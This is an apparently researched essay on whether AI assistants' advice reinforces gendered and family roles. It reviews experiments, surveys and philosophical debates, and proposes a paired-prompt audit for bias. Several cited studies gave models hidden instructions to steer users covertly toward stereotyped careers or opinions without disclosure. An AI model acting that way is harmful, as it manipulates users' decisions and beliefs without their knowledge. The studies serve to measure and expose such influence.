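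But so did 59.5% of the people who only chatted about hobbies. Much of the 75.6% may therefore reflect easy suggestions or a general willingness to say yes. Nobody checked what participants actually did. Career advice had the lowest rate of the three subjects, at 64.8%.

Other results suggest that the advice does influence what people do. People said they followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. They were also more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which is hard to explain if they were only doing what they had already planned. This is a correlation, though, because the researchers didn't vary how surprising the advice was.

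Giving the model a participant's demographic details, questionnaire answers and a description of the problem raised the rate of following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. More information about a user gives an assistant more basis for inferring her social role, and may also make her slightly more likely to follow its advice. The trial can't show whether the demographic details or the description of the problem made the difference.

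Following the advice didn't bring lasting benefits. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than the control group, who had talked about hobbies, and by the follow-up there was no difference in well-being. This is little evidence for or against role reinforcement. The marketing manager who asked for remote days instead of company shares may be content three weeks later because the financial loss takes years to appear.

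### Liking the advice without acting on it

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour instead of asking about it. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

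People may say they trust an AI assistant and still ignore its advice. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

The result is weaker evidence against influence than it seems. When the AI and human advisers named an amount, they suggested almost the same donation (£36.70 and £35.90), so participants had little difference to act on. The comparison with no advice was also inconclusive, because the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if AI advice had no effect as if it had one.

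Maier and colleagues also asked ChatGPT directly how it would divide the money, and it gave the charity the full £97 in all 20 attempts. In conversation it recommended far less, apparently because it adapted to the person it was talking to. Many of the audits of pay and education used only single requests. The gaps they found might shrink in a longer conversation, once a woman says what she wants, or grow if she reveals more about her family.

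### Career plans written with a biased assistant

The closest test of gendered advice is a June 2026 experiment by Hossain and colleagues. In a supervised lab, 123 undergraduates each wrote a career plan for a fictional recent graduate. The researchers randomly assigned each student a male or female graduate. Each student worked either alone, with a neutral assistant, or with a biased one.

Both assistants used Llama 3.3 70B, and only their hidden instructions differed. The neutral one had to base its suggestions on the graduate's experience and skills. The biased one had to steer men towards typically male jobs and women towards typically female ones, without disclosing it. Students with an assistant had to send it at least three requests, but wrote the final text themselves.

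A classifier then measured the share of sentences in each plan that were "agentic", meaning they described independence, goals or achievement. The researchers also counted a recommended job as stereotypical if more than 60% of US workers in that job shared the graduate's gender.

| Help with the plan | Agentic sentences, male graduate | Agentic sentences, female graduate | Plans with a stereotypical job |
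|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Neutral assistant | 68% | 64% | 39% |
| Biased assistant | 72% | 48% | 71% |

The biased assistant changed the plans for women much more than those for men. It led to 70% of the plans for women recommending a mostly female job, compared with 15% with the neutral assistant. For men, the share recommending a mostly male job was 74% with the biased assistant and 62% with the neutral one. None of the students reported noticing anything unusual about the suggestions, and both groups thought their assistant had influenced them to about the same degree.

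The instructions made this assistant far more biased than an ordinary one is likely to be. When it wrote plans on its own, it gave 93.5% of the women a job held mostly by women, so the students seem to have resisted some of its suggestions. A milder bias might have a much smaller effect, or it might be harder to resist because it is less obvious.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that students can "unknowingly internalize gender stereotypes" this way, but the essays show only what the students were willing to hand in. A student who accepts "nurse" as a fictional woman's job may have no intention of becoming a nurse herself. She has much more reason to question a suggestion about her own career.

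### Changing opinions while helping someone write

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people to test whether a writing assistant changes what people think as well as what they write (*Science Advances*, 2026). Participants wrote short essays on subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Some received autocomplete suggestions from a model that the researchers had told to favour one side.

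In the first experiment, people who saw the suggestions were almost half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. In the second experiment, which measured opinions weeks beforehand, people who saw the suggestions again moved towards the model's position, while the control group's opinions didn't shift.

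Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Warning people about the bias beforehand, or telling them afterwards, didn't reduce the effect. This is discouraging for remedies such as a note telling a user that the assistant put leave first because she married recently. Unlike a general warning, though, such a note identifies a specific assumption she can correct.

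Suppose the newly married woman is writing to her parents about her job, and the assistant keeps completing her sentences with words about putting family first. These experiments suggest that her view could move a little in that direction. But people probably hold firmer views about their own marriages than about standardised testing, and the experiments measured only short-term effects.

AI advice can also weaken stereotypes. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose traits for male and female characters. AI suggestions that reinforced gender stereotypes made participants' choices more stereotyped, while suggestions that challenged stereotypes reversed the pattern.

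### What happens when human advisers do the same

Research on human advisers comes closer to people's own career decisions. In Gallen and Wasserman's *Informed Choices* (2026), real college students messaged 10,000 professionals in finance, law, consulting and data science. When students asked about the pros and cons of a career, about 15% of the replies to women mentioned work–life balance, compared with 7% of the replies to men. In a separate survey, female students wanted to spend less time on that subject than male students did.

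Gallen and Wasserman then showed more than 400 students a description of management consulting, with or without a passage about its long hours and constant travel. The passage lowered women's stated chance of attending a workshop on entering the field by nearly 9 percentage points, and their chance of choosing a top firm over a smaller, lower-paying one by almost 10. It had less effect on men, particularly on their choice of firm.

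The passage, like the parental leave on the negotiation lists, is useful information that contributes to inequality when advisers give it mainly to women. Gallen and Wasserman estimate that after seven such conversations, the average woman would value the job as if it paid 13.1% less, and the average man as if it paid 3.4% less. They acknowledge that the advisers could be helping, since women don't always foresee how having children will change what they want.

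These results make it more plausible that an assistant's emphasis affects career plans. But they concern intentions rather than later careers, and students may take a consultant's account of the job more seriously than a chatbot's. They also complicate the comparison between assistants and human advisers, because a woman who would otherwise have asked a professional who stressed work–life balance might be no worse off with a mildly biased assistant.

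### How small differences add up

The MBA graduates' loss built up over 40 years, but a lower starting salary is costly within ten. Suppose a woman follows an assistant's advice and asks for $5,000 less than she otherwise would have, and the employer agrees to the lower figure but would also have agreed to the higher one. With raises of 3% a year, the difference grows from $5,000 in the first year to about $6,520 in the tenth. The total before tax is

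$5,000 × (1.03<sup>10</sup> − 1) / 0.03 ≈ $57,300.

Without raises, the loss would be $50,000, so most of it comes from repeating the original difference each year. Both this estimate and the MBA estimate hold only if no later job closes the gap.

The employer's agreement is a big assumption. In *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality*, Roussille (2024) studied a recruitment site where engineers had to post the salary they wanted. Women asked for 2.9% less than men with comparable résumés, but their final offers were only 1.4% lower. If about half of a $5,000 difference in requests reached the final offer, the ten-year loss would be closer to $27,700. This adjustment is rough, but it shows why we can't assume that a gap in advice leads to an equal gap in pay.

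Effects too small to notice in one person can also matter across many users. Suppose a million women ask for salary advice in a year, and the advice lowers starting pay by $5,000 for 2% of them. Those 20,000 women would lose a total of $100 million in the first year alone.

Human advisers give biased advice too, but they may be biased in different directions. A popular assistant can give millions of people advice with the same slant, and in the negotiation audit all four models' advice on pay favoured men. Anthropic classed 26% of requests for personal guidance as professional or career questions. That is about 1.5% of all conversations with Claude, and only some of those will concern pay.

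### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

People often ignore advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. This tendency offers some protection when an assistant tells a wife to resign because wives should. It offers less when the assistant lists sensible benefits in an order that favors one choice, because the user has no bad argument to reject.

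Many people also ask someone else for advice. In 22% of the guidance conversations that Anthropic studied, users mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals. The share who have asked others is probably higher, since some users may not mention it. A sister who negotiated shares at her own firm could undo the effect of the list, and a mother who thinks a young wife needs flexible hours could strengthen it.

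Users may also already hold the expectation that the advice reflects. Even the students who worked without AI in the career-plan experiment used less agentic language about women. If the marketing manager was already going to ask for remote work, the assistant's list didn't change her request, although she could truthfully say that she followed it. Surveys of how often people follow advice will therefore overstate how often it changes their decisions.

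### A study that could settle the question

A better study would begin before people ask for advice. Researchers could recruit women and men who are about to negotiate a job offer, and record what each person wants, what they plan to ask for and who they expect will look after any children. They would then randomly assign each person to one of three groups:

- The first group uses an ordinary assistant that knows the user's name and gender.
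- The second uses the same assistant, but software removes the name and other signs of gender before the request reaches the model.
- The third negotiates without AI.

Nobody would receive deliberately biased advice, which avoids an ethical problem. The researchers would save every conversation, collect the requests and signed offers, and ask participants about pay, promotion, working hours and childcare each year for at least five years.

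Comparing the conversations of the first two groups would show whether the advice differs. The requests and offers would show whether that difference affected what people did, and the yearly surveys would show whether the effect lasted. The third group would show whether using an assistant at all is better or worse than relying on family and colleagues. Because the researchers would know what each woman wanted at the start, they could also tell whether the advice had steered her away from her aims or helped her get the leave she wanted.

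Existing trials suggest that parts of this are practical. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days, and varied only what the model knew about them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a trial in which one group stopped using AI for a period, and 442 participants answered a survey two weeks after it ended. Following people for five years would be much harder, and keeping the third group away from AI for that long would probably be impossible. Having them avoid AI only during the negotiation might be enough.

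The study would also have to be large. If the ordinary assistant lowered the proportion of women who ask for company shares from 30% to 27%, researchers would need about 3,500 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an effect on pay could require more women, because salaries vary so much for other reasons.

Even a trial of that size could miss effects on society. If fewer women ask for shares, employers may stop offering shares to women, including those in the comparison groups and those who have never used an assistant. A developer could change the advice in some cities earlier than in others, and researchers could then look for this effect by comparing what employers in the two groups of cities offer all workers.

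## When respect for a role becomes support for a hierarchy

A large trial might show that an assistant's advice led more wives to quit their jobs. That alone wouldn't make the advice bad, because some of those women may have wanted to stay at home. Judging the result requires a view on when a role deserves respect as part of someone's life and when it keeps her beneath somebody else.

Philosophers have argued for decades about when respect for a role becomes support for a hierarchy, mostly by asking what governments should tolerate in minority communities. Some of their arguments apply only loosely to an AI assistant, which can't ban a custom or annul a marriage. But an assistant may have to interpret what a woman in a restrictive family says she wants, and their arguments about how to do that apply directly.

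### Whose account of a custom counts

In the late 1990s, political philosopher Susan Moller Okin asked whether multiculturalism is bad for women. Multiculturalism here means accommodating minority cultures instead of making their members assimilate, sometimes by giving a group special rights to preserve its way of life. As Kukathas (2001) recounts in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, Okin argued that most cultures are patriarchal, and that many of the minorities claiming such rights are more patriarchal than the surrounding society. Much of men's control happens at home, where outsiders rarely see it. A government that helps a group preserve its customs may therefore help its men control its women.

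Okin's critics mostly agreed that forced marriage is wrong, but objected to how she interpreted less extreme customs. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, points to Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure conservative parents that school wouldn't corrupt them and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. He adds that in some societies women have low status when young and great authority as grandmothers, so a single judgment about "women" there can mislead. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, accuses Okin of "monolithic" portraits of minority cultures. Volpp (2001), in *Feminism versus Multiculturalism*, questions her premise that Western societies subordinate women less.

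In *Susan Okin Responds*, Okin replies that a grandmother's high status comes partly from having raised her children and grandchildren to fit their prescribed roles. The grandmother therefore has good reason to defend the rules, and her contentment is weak evidence of what her granddaughter wants. For this reason, Okin wants outsiders to consult young women separately. She expects the young women to disagree with one another, as they did about headscarves.

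Parekh and Okin disagree less than they seem to. Parekh calls it patronising to treat women who reject feminism as indoctrinated, then concedes that they often are brainwashed. He wants to avoid both accepting their view of themselves uncritically and imposing another one. Talking to the young woman is one way to do this, and an assistant can do it more easily than a government because she may already be asking it for advice. Parekh and Okin differ more over what to do when the answer remains unclear. Parekh would insist on basic rights and go no further, while Okin would hesitate to give the group any special rights.

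### Is a right to leave enough?

Kukathas agrees with Okin that feminism and multiculturalism conflict, but he sides with multiculturalism. His version gives groups no subsidies, no exemptions from the law and no guarantee of survival if their members drift away. But the government leaves them alone, however illiberal they are, as long as members go along with the customs and can leave. He still supports courts that annul forced marriages, because a family can't expect the wider society to enforce its norms against a daughter.

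Okin objected that members may go along only because they lack power or have learned from birth to expect little, and that families can make it very hard for a daughter to use her rights. Kukathas accepts that such imbalances exist, but argues that a government strong enough to correct them may make them worse, because the elites who dominate a community are also well placed to capture the institutions above it. He cites Australia, where officials with mostly good intentions took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and placed them in white foster homes. He also argues that dismissing a woman's preferences as inauthentic won't strengthen her voice if her upbringing has weakened it.

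The argument about government power is weaker when applied to an assistant, because a user can ignore its advice. But if one company's model told millions of families how to live, the company would have the kind of concentrated influence Kukathas distrusts, whether it wanted to reform those families or preserve them. The argument about dismissing a woman's preferences applies fully to an assistant.

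The right to leave is the weaker part of his case. In her 2001 talk *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, Okin borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that how easily people can leave affects how much say they have while they stay. If a husband can divorce easily and his wife can't, he has more power in every argument about money or children, even if he never threatens to go. Okin's example is Israel, where Orthodox law governs divorce between Jews. A wife can't remarry until her husband grants her a bill of divorce, and some husbands extort money for it.

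Income has a similar effect. *Women's Work and Agency in Rural South India* credits the economist Amartya Sen with the argument that earning gives a woman a stronger fallback position and a clearer perception of her own well-being. A wife who resigns from her job keeps her legal right to leave the marriage, but that right becomes harder to use, and she may lose some of her say at home. Knowing this is useful to her even if she never considers divorce.

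### How a marriage rule supports a hierarchy

A right to leave also helps a person less when other groups won't let them in. Ambedkar (1917) argues in *Castes in India* that endogamy, or marriage only within the group, is the only feature peculiar to caste. In other societies people can move between classes, but a caste is a class closed to outsiders. "Some closed the door: others found it closed against them," he writes. Renouncing caste doesn't make a Dalit man acceptable to a Brahmin family as a son-in-law, so the right to leave that Kukathas defends would do little for him.

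Ambedkar explains how a caste can keep its members from marrying outsiders. In a caste with equal numbers of marriageable men and women, a wife whose husband dies becomes what Ambedkar calls a "surplus woman". If she remarries outside the caste, she breaks its rule. If she remarries inside it, she leaves one fewer man for the women who have yet to marry, and one of them may then marry outside. The caste can prevent both outcomes by burning the widow with her husband or by forbidding her to remarry.

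In Ambedkar's account, a widower threatened endogamy, or marriage within the caste, just as a widow did. But men had the power to avoid being burned or forced to stay unmarried, so the caste found him a bride among girls not yet old enough to marry. Widow-burning, enforced widowhood and child marriage thus all helped to preserve endogamy. Ambedkar argues that people praised these customs as ideals of devotion because they were too shocking to survive without praise.

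Ambedkar's history is speculative, since he infers that Brahmins were the first to stop marrying outside their group largely from how strictly they observed the customs. His analysis of the mechanism is stronger, and it matters for advice. A rule about whom people marry can lead to many other restrictions, which in this case fell mainly on women. A man can also follow the rule gladly, harm nobody in his own household and still help keep other people out. Halley similarly argues in *Culture Constrains* that common ownership of tribal land constrains a tribe's members whatever anyone intended.

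*On Ambedkar Jayanti, Remembering the Annihilation of Caste* (The Wire, 2019) excerpts a speech that Ambedkar wrote in 1936. In it, he calls intermarriage the real remedy for caste but compares campaigns to organise such marriages to "forced feeding". He argues that people observe caste because they are deeply religious, so reformers should challenge the scriptures that teach it instead of blaming the believers. By this reasoning, an assistant shouldn't push a Brahmin man to look for a Dalit wife for the good of society.

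### Roles as part of a good life

Okin and Kukathas both treat a role as something a person could, in principle, give up. The philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont reject this view in their work on Confucian role ethics. In their reading of the Confucian classics, nobody exists as an individual before taking on roles. A woman is the daughter, sister, friend and teacher she has become by living with particular people, and she becomes good by living those relationships well. The family comes first because it is where children learn to care for others.

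On this view, it makes little sense to ask an eldest son what he wants apart from being a son. This challenges any definition of role reinforcement that contrasts role expectations with a person's own considered aims. Such a definition can still work, because those aims may include caring for his parents. But an assistant that searched for a "real" wish beneath every family duty would assume an idea of the self that many of its users don't share.

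Role ethics also requires more than obedience. Parents have duties to their children, and the *Classic of Filial Piety* teaches that a son must object when his father is about to do wrong. The KIDBench rule against coaching Chinese children to confront their parents reflects this tradition's deference to parents better than its duty to object.

History is a serious difficulty for role ethics. In *Bargaining with Patriarchy*, Kandiyoti (1988) includes Confucian households among the clearest examples of what she calls classic patriarchy, in which a young bride ranks below all the men and the older women. Ames and Rosemont acknowledge the sexism of past Confucian societies but think people can change what a role involves without giving up role ethics.

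If they are right, it matters whether the duties in a family are mutual, and whether a daughter-in-law can object and still be considered a good one. If the duties are all hers and she may not question them, an assistant that "respects her role" supports other people's power over her.

### Wanting what is available

A person may sincerely want a subordinate role because she has never had a real chance of anything else. Sen argued that people in lasting hardship often reduce their wishes to what they can get, so their contentment is a poor guide to how well they live. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum addresses this problem with a list of capabilities that everyone should have, including health, education and control over one's surroundings. She doesn't require anyone to use them all. A person with plenty of food may choose to fast, which is different from starving. Similarly, a woman who could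 keep her job may choose to stay at home.

Adaptation alone can't discredit a preference, because everyone adapts. A dancer who stops performing at 35 and comes to love teaching has adjusted to restricted options, but few people would question her preference. An adviser who calls a preference adaptive has to explain what was wrong with the options, and even then doesn't know whether the person should choose differently now.

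Kandiyoti argues that many women who seem to accept subordination are making the best deal they can. She calls this a "patriarchal bargain", in which a woman, negotiating from the weaker position, offers obedience and propriety in return for protection. Under classic patriarchy, a bride enters her husband's household with almost no property and serves her mother-in-law. When her own sons marry, she gains authority over their wives, so she may defend a system that once made her miserable.

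Women with better alternatives often refuse a bad deal. Kandiyoti describes a rice-growing scheme in the Gambia that gave irrigated land and credit only to men. By custom, the women grew their own crops and didn't owe their husbands free labour on the new fields, so the men had to pay their wives or lend them irrigated land to get their help.

In *Minds of Their Own*, Narayan (2002) warns against two stereotypes of women. The "prisoner of patriarchy" follows its rules only because others force her to, while the "dupe of patriarchy" believes in all of them. The veiled Pirzada women Narayan discusses fit neither description. They complained that their burqas made them faint in the heat and trip into drains, but they also cared about their reputations and their elders' approval. Some used the burqa to slip off to the cinema unrecognised.

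Narayan sees such choices as bundles, in which a woman accepts parts she dislikes to get parts she wants because she lacks the power to separate them. Narayan counts a choice as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without outright coercion, even under heavy social pressure. She proposes this low standard to stop governments from overriding women's choices. An adviser can respect a choice that meets this standard and still help the woman separate the bundle. For example, a woman who wants to be at home with her children but hates asking for money may be able to negotiate her own bank account.

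The philosopher Serene Khader keeps the concept of adaptive preferences but uses it more cautiously. She applies it to preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, formed in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones. Suspecting such a preference is a reason to talk to the person and improve her options, without assuming she can't think for herself. She may have reasons an outsider has missed.

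Herr (2019), reviewing *Decolonizing Universalism*, describes Khader's later argument that feminists can oppose sexist oppression everywhere without asking everyone to adopt Western liberal values. An assistant could similarly point out to a wife that she has no money of her own, without telling her to value independence above family.

### Three requests

Suppose a physiotherapist with two small children wants to stop working until the younger one starts school. She has thought about it for a year and asks an AI assistant how to tell her employer.

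Most of these positions support helping her. Kukathas and Narayan consider it enough that nobody has coerced her. Ames and Rosemont hold that raising children can be central to a good life. Nussbaum would mainly be concerned with whether she could have chosen otherwise, which she could, because she has a profession and a job.

Okin and Parekh disagree about what else the assistant should say. Okin's argument about leaving is a reason to mention savings in the wife's own name, pension contributions from her husband's income and how to keep her licence to practise. Parekh might find it intrusive to treat a contented wife as if she were planning for divorce. A few sentences on these topics seem justified, because the information is also useful if her husband falls ill or loses his job. The assistant should give the same information to a father with the same plan.

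Suppose Kamala, whose daughter-in-law Priya has stopped cooking, decides that Priya should give up her accounting job. Kamala asks an assistant how to persuade Priya and adds that she is lonely in the afternoons. Because the decision is about Priya's life, Kamala's endorsement of the role can't justify it on any of these views. Even Kukathas, who defends groups against outside interference, holds that their authority depends on their members' acquiescence.

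Kandiyoti offers the most sympathetic account of Kamala. If Kamala spent years serving her own mother-in-law, she may have expected the same service in return, and Priya's career takes that away. Kandiyoti calls this loss a genuine tragedy for the generation caught in between. She cites Margery Wolf's research on suicide among women in China. Rates had been highest among young women, especially new brides, but from the 1930s they rose sharply among women over 45. Wolf linked the change to sons' new freedom to choose their wives, which left older women with less power and respect. Even if Kamala has suffered a real loss, Priya hasn't agreed to make up for it.

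If family roles are reciprocal, Kamala also owes Priya consideration, and her son Arjun owes his mother care. It is harder to decide whether the assistant should help Kamala persuade Priya at all. Kukathas's position would allow honest persuasion, since Priya can refuse. Okin's attention to power inside the home calls for more caution, because Priya lives in Kamala's house and may hear even a polite request as a threat.

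The assistant should therefore decline to write a case for resignation and explain that it hasn't heard from Priya. It can still help Kamala ask both Priya and Arjun for more company.

The third request comes from a software engineer in Hanoi who has an offer from a firm in Toronto. He is the eldest of three children, and his father recently had a stroke. He has decided to decline the offer and wants help writing the email.

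Ames and Rosemont could see this as a man living well as a son. Narayan's account allows for more regret, since the son may want to be near his father and still resent losing the job. Under Nussbaum's approach, it would also matter whether he is staying only because his parents can't get decent care without him. If so, his choice deserves respect, but his family still needs better options.

Okin would also care who will get his father out of bed each morning. If the engineer expects his wife or sister to do it, he has committed her to a sacrifice as well as himself. The assistant should ask him who will do the daily care, and could mention that firms sometimes delay a start date. If he still wants to decline, it should write the email. Urging him to put himself first would override his stated preference.

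### Six possible dividing lines

The philosophers disagree more about their reasons than about their answers to these requests. Even so, none of the obvious tests for when advice supports a hierarchy works on its own.

An assistant can be at fault even when the user introduces the role. Kamala did so in her request, and helping her get Priya to resign would still support a hierarchy. Introducing a role can also be useful, as when an assistant warns an inter-caste couple about what their relatives may expect. In the marketing manager's list, however, the problem was that the assistant introduced the role itself, relying on a form of statistical discrimination.

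The physiotherapist endorses the role, unlike a wife whose husband is pushing her to resign. That endorsement has to come from the person who will live with the role, so Kamala can't give it on Priya's behalf. But endorsement doesn't show that a role is just. Kukathas describes a bride who doesn't want to marry but complies out of respect for her parents and a deep belief that it is her duty. He considers her position even worse than that of a coerced bride who can run away, because she seems to have made a genuine choice. People can also resist a role that is just, as when a father rejects the expectation that he support his children but still owes them support.

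People may also endorse a role because someone is listening. *Inside the Kin Network* (Khalil and Warner, 2026) describes an analysis by Raza and Pals of Pakistani surveys that asked whether a husband is ever justified in beating his wife. Women whom no relative overheard gave answers similar to men's, while those overheard by a relative had 92% higher odds of accepting the violence. That increase would raise an acceptance rate of 40% to about 56%.

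The two groups of women may have differed in other ways, since families that listen to a woman's interview may also be more controlling. Still, an assistant that reads "I'm happy to obey him" can't tell whether the woman's husband reads her messages.

Another possible test is who bears the burden. It explains why the engineer's plan looks worse if his wife will do the nursing. But the test misses cases where a person bears the whole burden of her own subordination. Kandiyoti notes that in Muslim communities under classic patriarchy, a woman who claims her inheritance may lose her brothers' support, which is her only recourse if her husband mistreats or divorces her. If she gives up the land to keep their support, the loss is hers, and the property stays with men. Conversely, if the engineer moved to Toronto, his parents would bear a burden, but he wouldn't be dominating them.

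A choice means little if refusing would bring violence or homelessness. In that case, advice to comply for now may protect someone without endorsing the people who threaten her. But even if a Brahmin man who asks for help finding a Brahmin wife could marry anyone without trouble from his family, his choice would still help keep the castes apart.

An answer should usually include alternatives, but including them doesn't make everything in it acceptable. An assistant could give Kamala five options, one of which is an effective script for wearing Priya down. Some alternatives may also be unrealistic, since a carer on a low income may not be able to afford paid respite care. The physiotherapist has already spent a year thinking, so she doesn't need to review every alternative before getting help with her letter.

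The law is most useful in extreme cases. Forcing someone to marry has been a specific crime in England and Wales since 2014, and an assistant shouldn't help a father do it, whatever his customs. But a husband can usually pressure his wife to resign without breaking any law. The law can also create inequality, as Israel's divorce rules do, or prohibit something a woman wants to do. For this reason, Narayan opposes forcing women to unveil, and doubts it is any less patriarchal than forcing them to veil.

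These tests work better together. An assistant should consider danger and the law first, because they can rule out an answer whatever the user wants. It should then ask whose life the role will govern. If it is the user's own, the assistant should generally help, provided that the user knows the main drawbacks and has a realistic alternative, and that the plan doesn't assign the work to someone who hasn't agreed. If the assistant has inferred the role, it should check with the user before basing any advice on it.

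On this approach, advice supports a hierarchy when it treats a role as reason enough for someone to give something up, even though that person hasn't freely accepted the loss. Kamala's campaign for a resignation does this. The physiotherapist's letter does not, and neither does the engineer's email if he or a willing relative will provide the care.

Caste is harder to settle this way. When the Brahmin man looks only for a Brahmin wife, women he never meets lose an opportunity. A Dalit woman may also want to marry within her caste, but because she fears contempt from upper-caste in-laws. She is protecting herself from the ranking that his choice helps preserve. An assistant that treats them the same ignores this difference, but to help only her, it would have to investigate people's motives for marrying.

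One compromise is to help both of them search but never present caste as a measure of compatibility. Naik and colleagues' proposal would go further and stop models from using caste to exclude anyone. That would protect more people from being rejected because of their caste, but it could prevent the Dalit woman from avoiding families she has reason to fear.

### The harm in urging defiance

An assistant that looks for hierarchies can also find them where none exist. If it tells the engineer in Hanoi that he needs to live his own life, it applies a different role expectation, that a successful adult should put his career first. Many people hold that view, but he didn't express it. Narayan's "prisoner of patriarchy" reflects the same mistake, the assumption that every woman in a traditional family secretly wants what an outsider would want in her place.

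Criticism can also make reform less likely. Parekh warns that communities under constant attack tend to unite against their critics, and suggests giving members who already want change the help they ask for. Similarly, if a wife wants to keep working and stay close to her in-laws, an assistant could help her look for an arrangement they might accept before suggesting that she defy them. But she shouldn't need their approval to make a decision about her own job.

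Open defiance can have serious consequences for someone who depends on her family. An assistant might correctly tell a woman that she is entitled to a share of her father's land. If she then sues her brothers, she may win the land but lose the only people who would take her in if her husband became violent. She may still decide to claim it, but she needs to consider where she would live and who would help her before she sends a lawyer's letter.

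Khalil and Warner's survey data show how dangerous some seemingly empowering advice could be. They analysed answers from 15,065 Pakistani women who were or had been married. Women married to relatives were more likely to say that a husband could be justified in beating his wife. The difference appeared mainly when women were asked about a wife who went out without permission, refused sex or argued with her husband, and didn't extend to domestic failures such as burning food.

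The survey measured attitudes, not how often husbands hit their wives, and an association can't show that marrying a relative caused the difference. Even so, "stand your ground" could be dangerous advice in a household that regards arguing as grounds for violence. Asking a relative to mediate may not be safer, because in a marriage between cousins the wife's aunt may also be her mother-in-law.

The assistant should therefore find out what a user depends on before recommending a confrontation. It could ask who pays the rent, whether she can reach her own money and documents, and whether anyone has threatened her. If she decides to comply for now, the assistant should describe this as a way to stay safe and help her plan what comes next. Telling her that a good wife would comply might lead her to do the same thing that evening, but it would add to the pressure on her.

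Suppose two nineteen-year-olds in Birmingham each write that their parents have found them a husband. One has met the man twice, likes him and wants to know what to ask him about money and children. If the assistant treats her as a victim of forced marriage, it insults her and doesn't answer her question. The other doesn't want to marry, and her father has taken her passport and booked flights for July. If the assistant tells her to refuse him firmly, he may move the trip forward. She needs a safe way to contact the police or a specialist service without alerting her family, and may need to appear cooperative until she can. Their first messages could be identical, so the assistant should ask each woman what would happen if she said no.

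## How to test for role reinforcement

The test proposed below combines existing methods, and nobody appears to have run it as a whole. It takes paired prompts from audits like the one by Born and colleagues, checks on random variation from medical audits, and hidden user wishes from simulated conversations. Like other audits, it would measure the advice and not what people do with it.

### The gap between two versions of a request

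The basic measure in a paired-prompt audit is the gap between the two versions' scores:

gap = average score under cue A − average score under cue B.

The score can be a salary in dollars, or it can be 1 if an answer recommends leaving work and 0 if it doesn't. With 1s and 0s, each average is the percentage of answers that recommend leaving work, and the gap is in percentage points.

Each version needs many runs, because answers vary between attempts. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, even with the models set to answer the same way every time. The pain audit therefore reports, beside each gap, how much the answers vary when nothing changes and the smallest gap the test could reliably have detected. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language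 Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), the researchers checked whether the models' answers were stable before testing for bias. They dropped one model because its repeated predictions matched exactly only 3.7% of the time.

A test needs to include neutral rewordings as well as repeats of the same prompt, because any change in wording can change an answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed 14.9% of the time. When they reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, it changed 14.1% of the time.

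They also re-analysed an earlier study of medical advice. Of 24 comparisons, 14 showed more change than repeated runs did, but 12 of those 14 did not show reliably more change than rewording did. The re-analysis used only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed small effects.

A role test therefore needs a third version of each request, reworded but with the same meaning. The rewording should change about as much text as the identity swap does. On one of the medical questions, rewording 5% of the text changed 6% of the answers, and rewording 60% changed 14%.

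The direction of the changes also matters, because harmless rewording should push advice towards leaving work about as often as away from it, while a role expectation should push it the same way across stories. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when models guessed whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person from a man to a woman lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40%, although the final answer rarely changed.

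### Four kinds of request

Suppose the test includes a story about someone with a steady job who asks whether to keep it. The auditor writes four kinds of request:

| Request | What the user says |
|---|---|
| No role | Describes the job, the pay and the hours, and asks what to do |
| Identity cue only | Adds that she is a woman who married six months ago |
| Contested role | Also says that both families want her to stop work and run the household, and that she doesn't want to |
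| Endorsed role | Says the same about the families, but adds that she wants this too |

The auditor then swaps the person who holds the role, so that a newly married man sends the same requests. In a second story, the eldest daughter of a man who has had a stroke becomes the eldest son. The requests should say "my spouse", because using "my husband" or "my wife" would explicitly change the sex of two people at once, as the swap did in GAMA-Bench. Even with this wording, a model may assume that a woman's spouse is a man.

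The last change is to the speaker, so that the husband asks about his wife's job, or the eldest daughter's brother asks who should look after their father. Klem and Peters made a similar swap by presenting conflicts from both sides. In the contested and endorsed versions, the husband reports what his wife wants. In the cue-only version he doesn't mention it, which tests whether the assistant asks what she wants.

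Each story then has one version with no role and twelve that combine three kinds of request, two role holders and two speakers. Collecting 200 answers to each version of a story would take 2,600 requests per model, far fewer than the 20,000 that Born and colleagues sent to each model they tested.

A fair assistant should give similar advice to wives and husbands who mention only their marriage, and to wives and husbands who both resist a role. But its advice should differ greatly between a wife who wants to keep her job and a wife who wants to leave it, because an assistant that gives them similar answers is ignoring what they said.

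### What to record in each answer

A single rating for quality or fairness would hide how an answer steers someone. Five narrower scores would reveal more:

| Score | What the scorer records |
|---|---|
| Action | Whether the main recommendation is to follow the role, depart from it or neither |
| Options | Which realistic choices the answer presents as open |
| Burden | Who does the work, loses the income or gives way under the plan |
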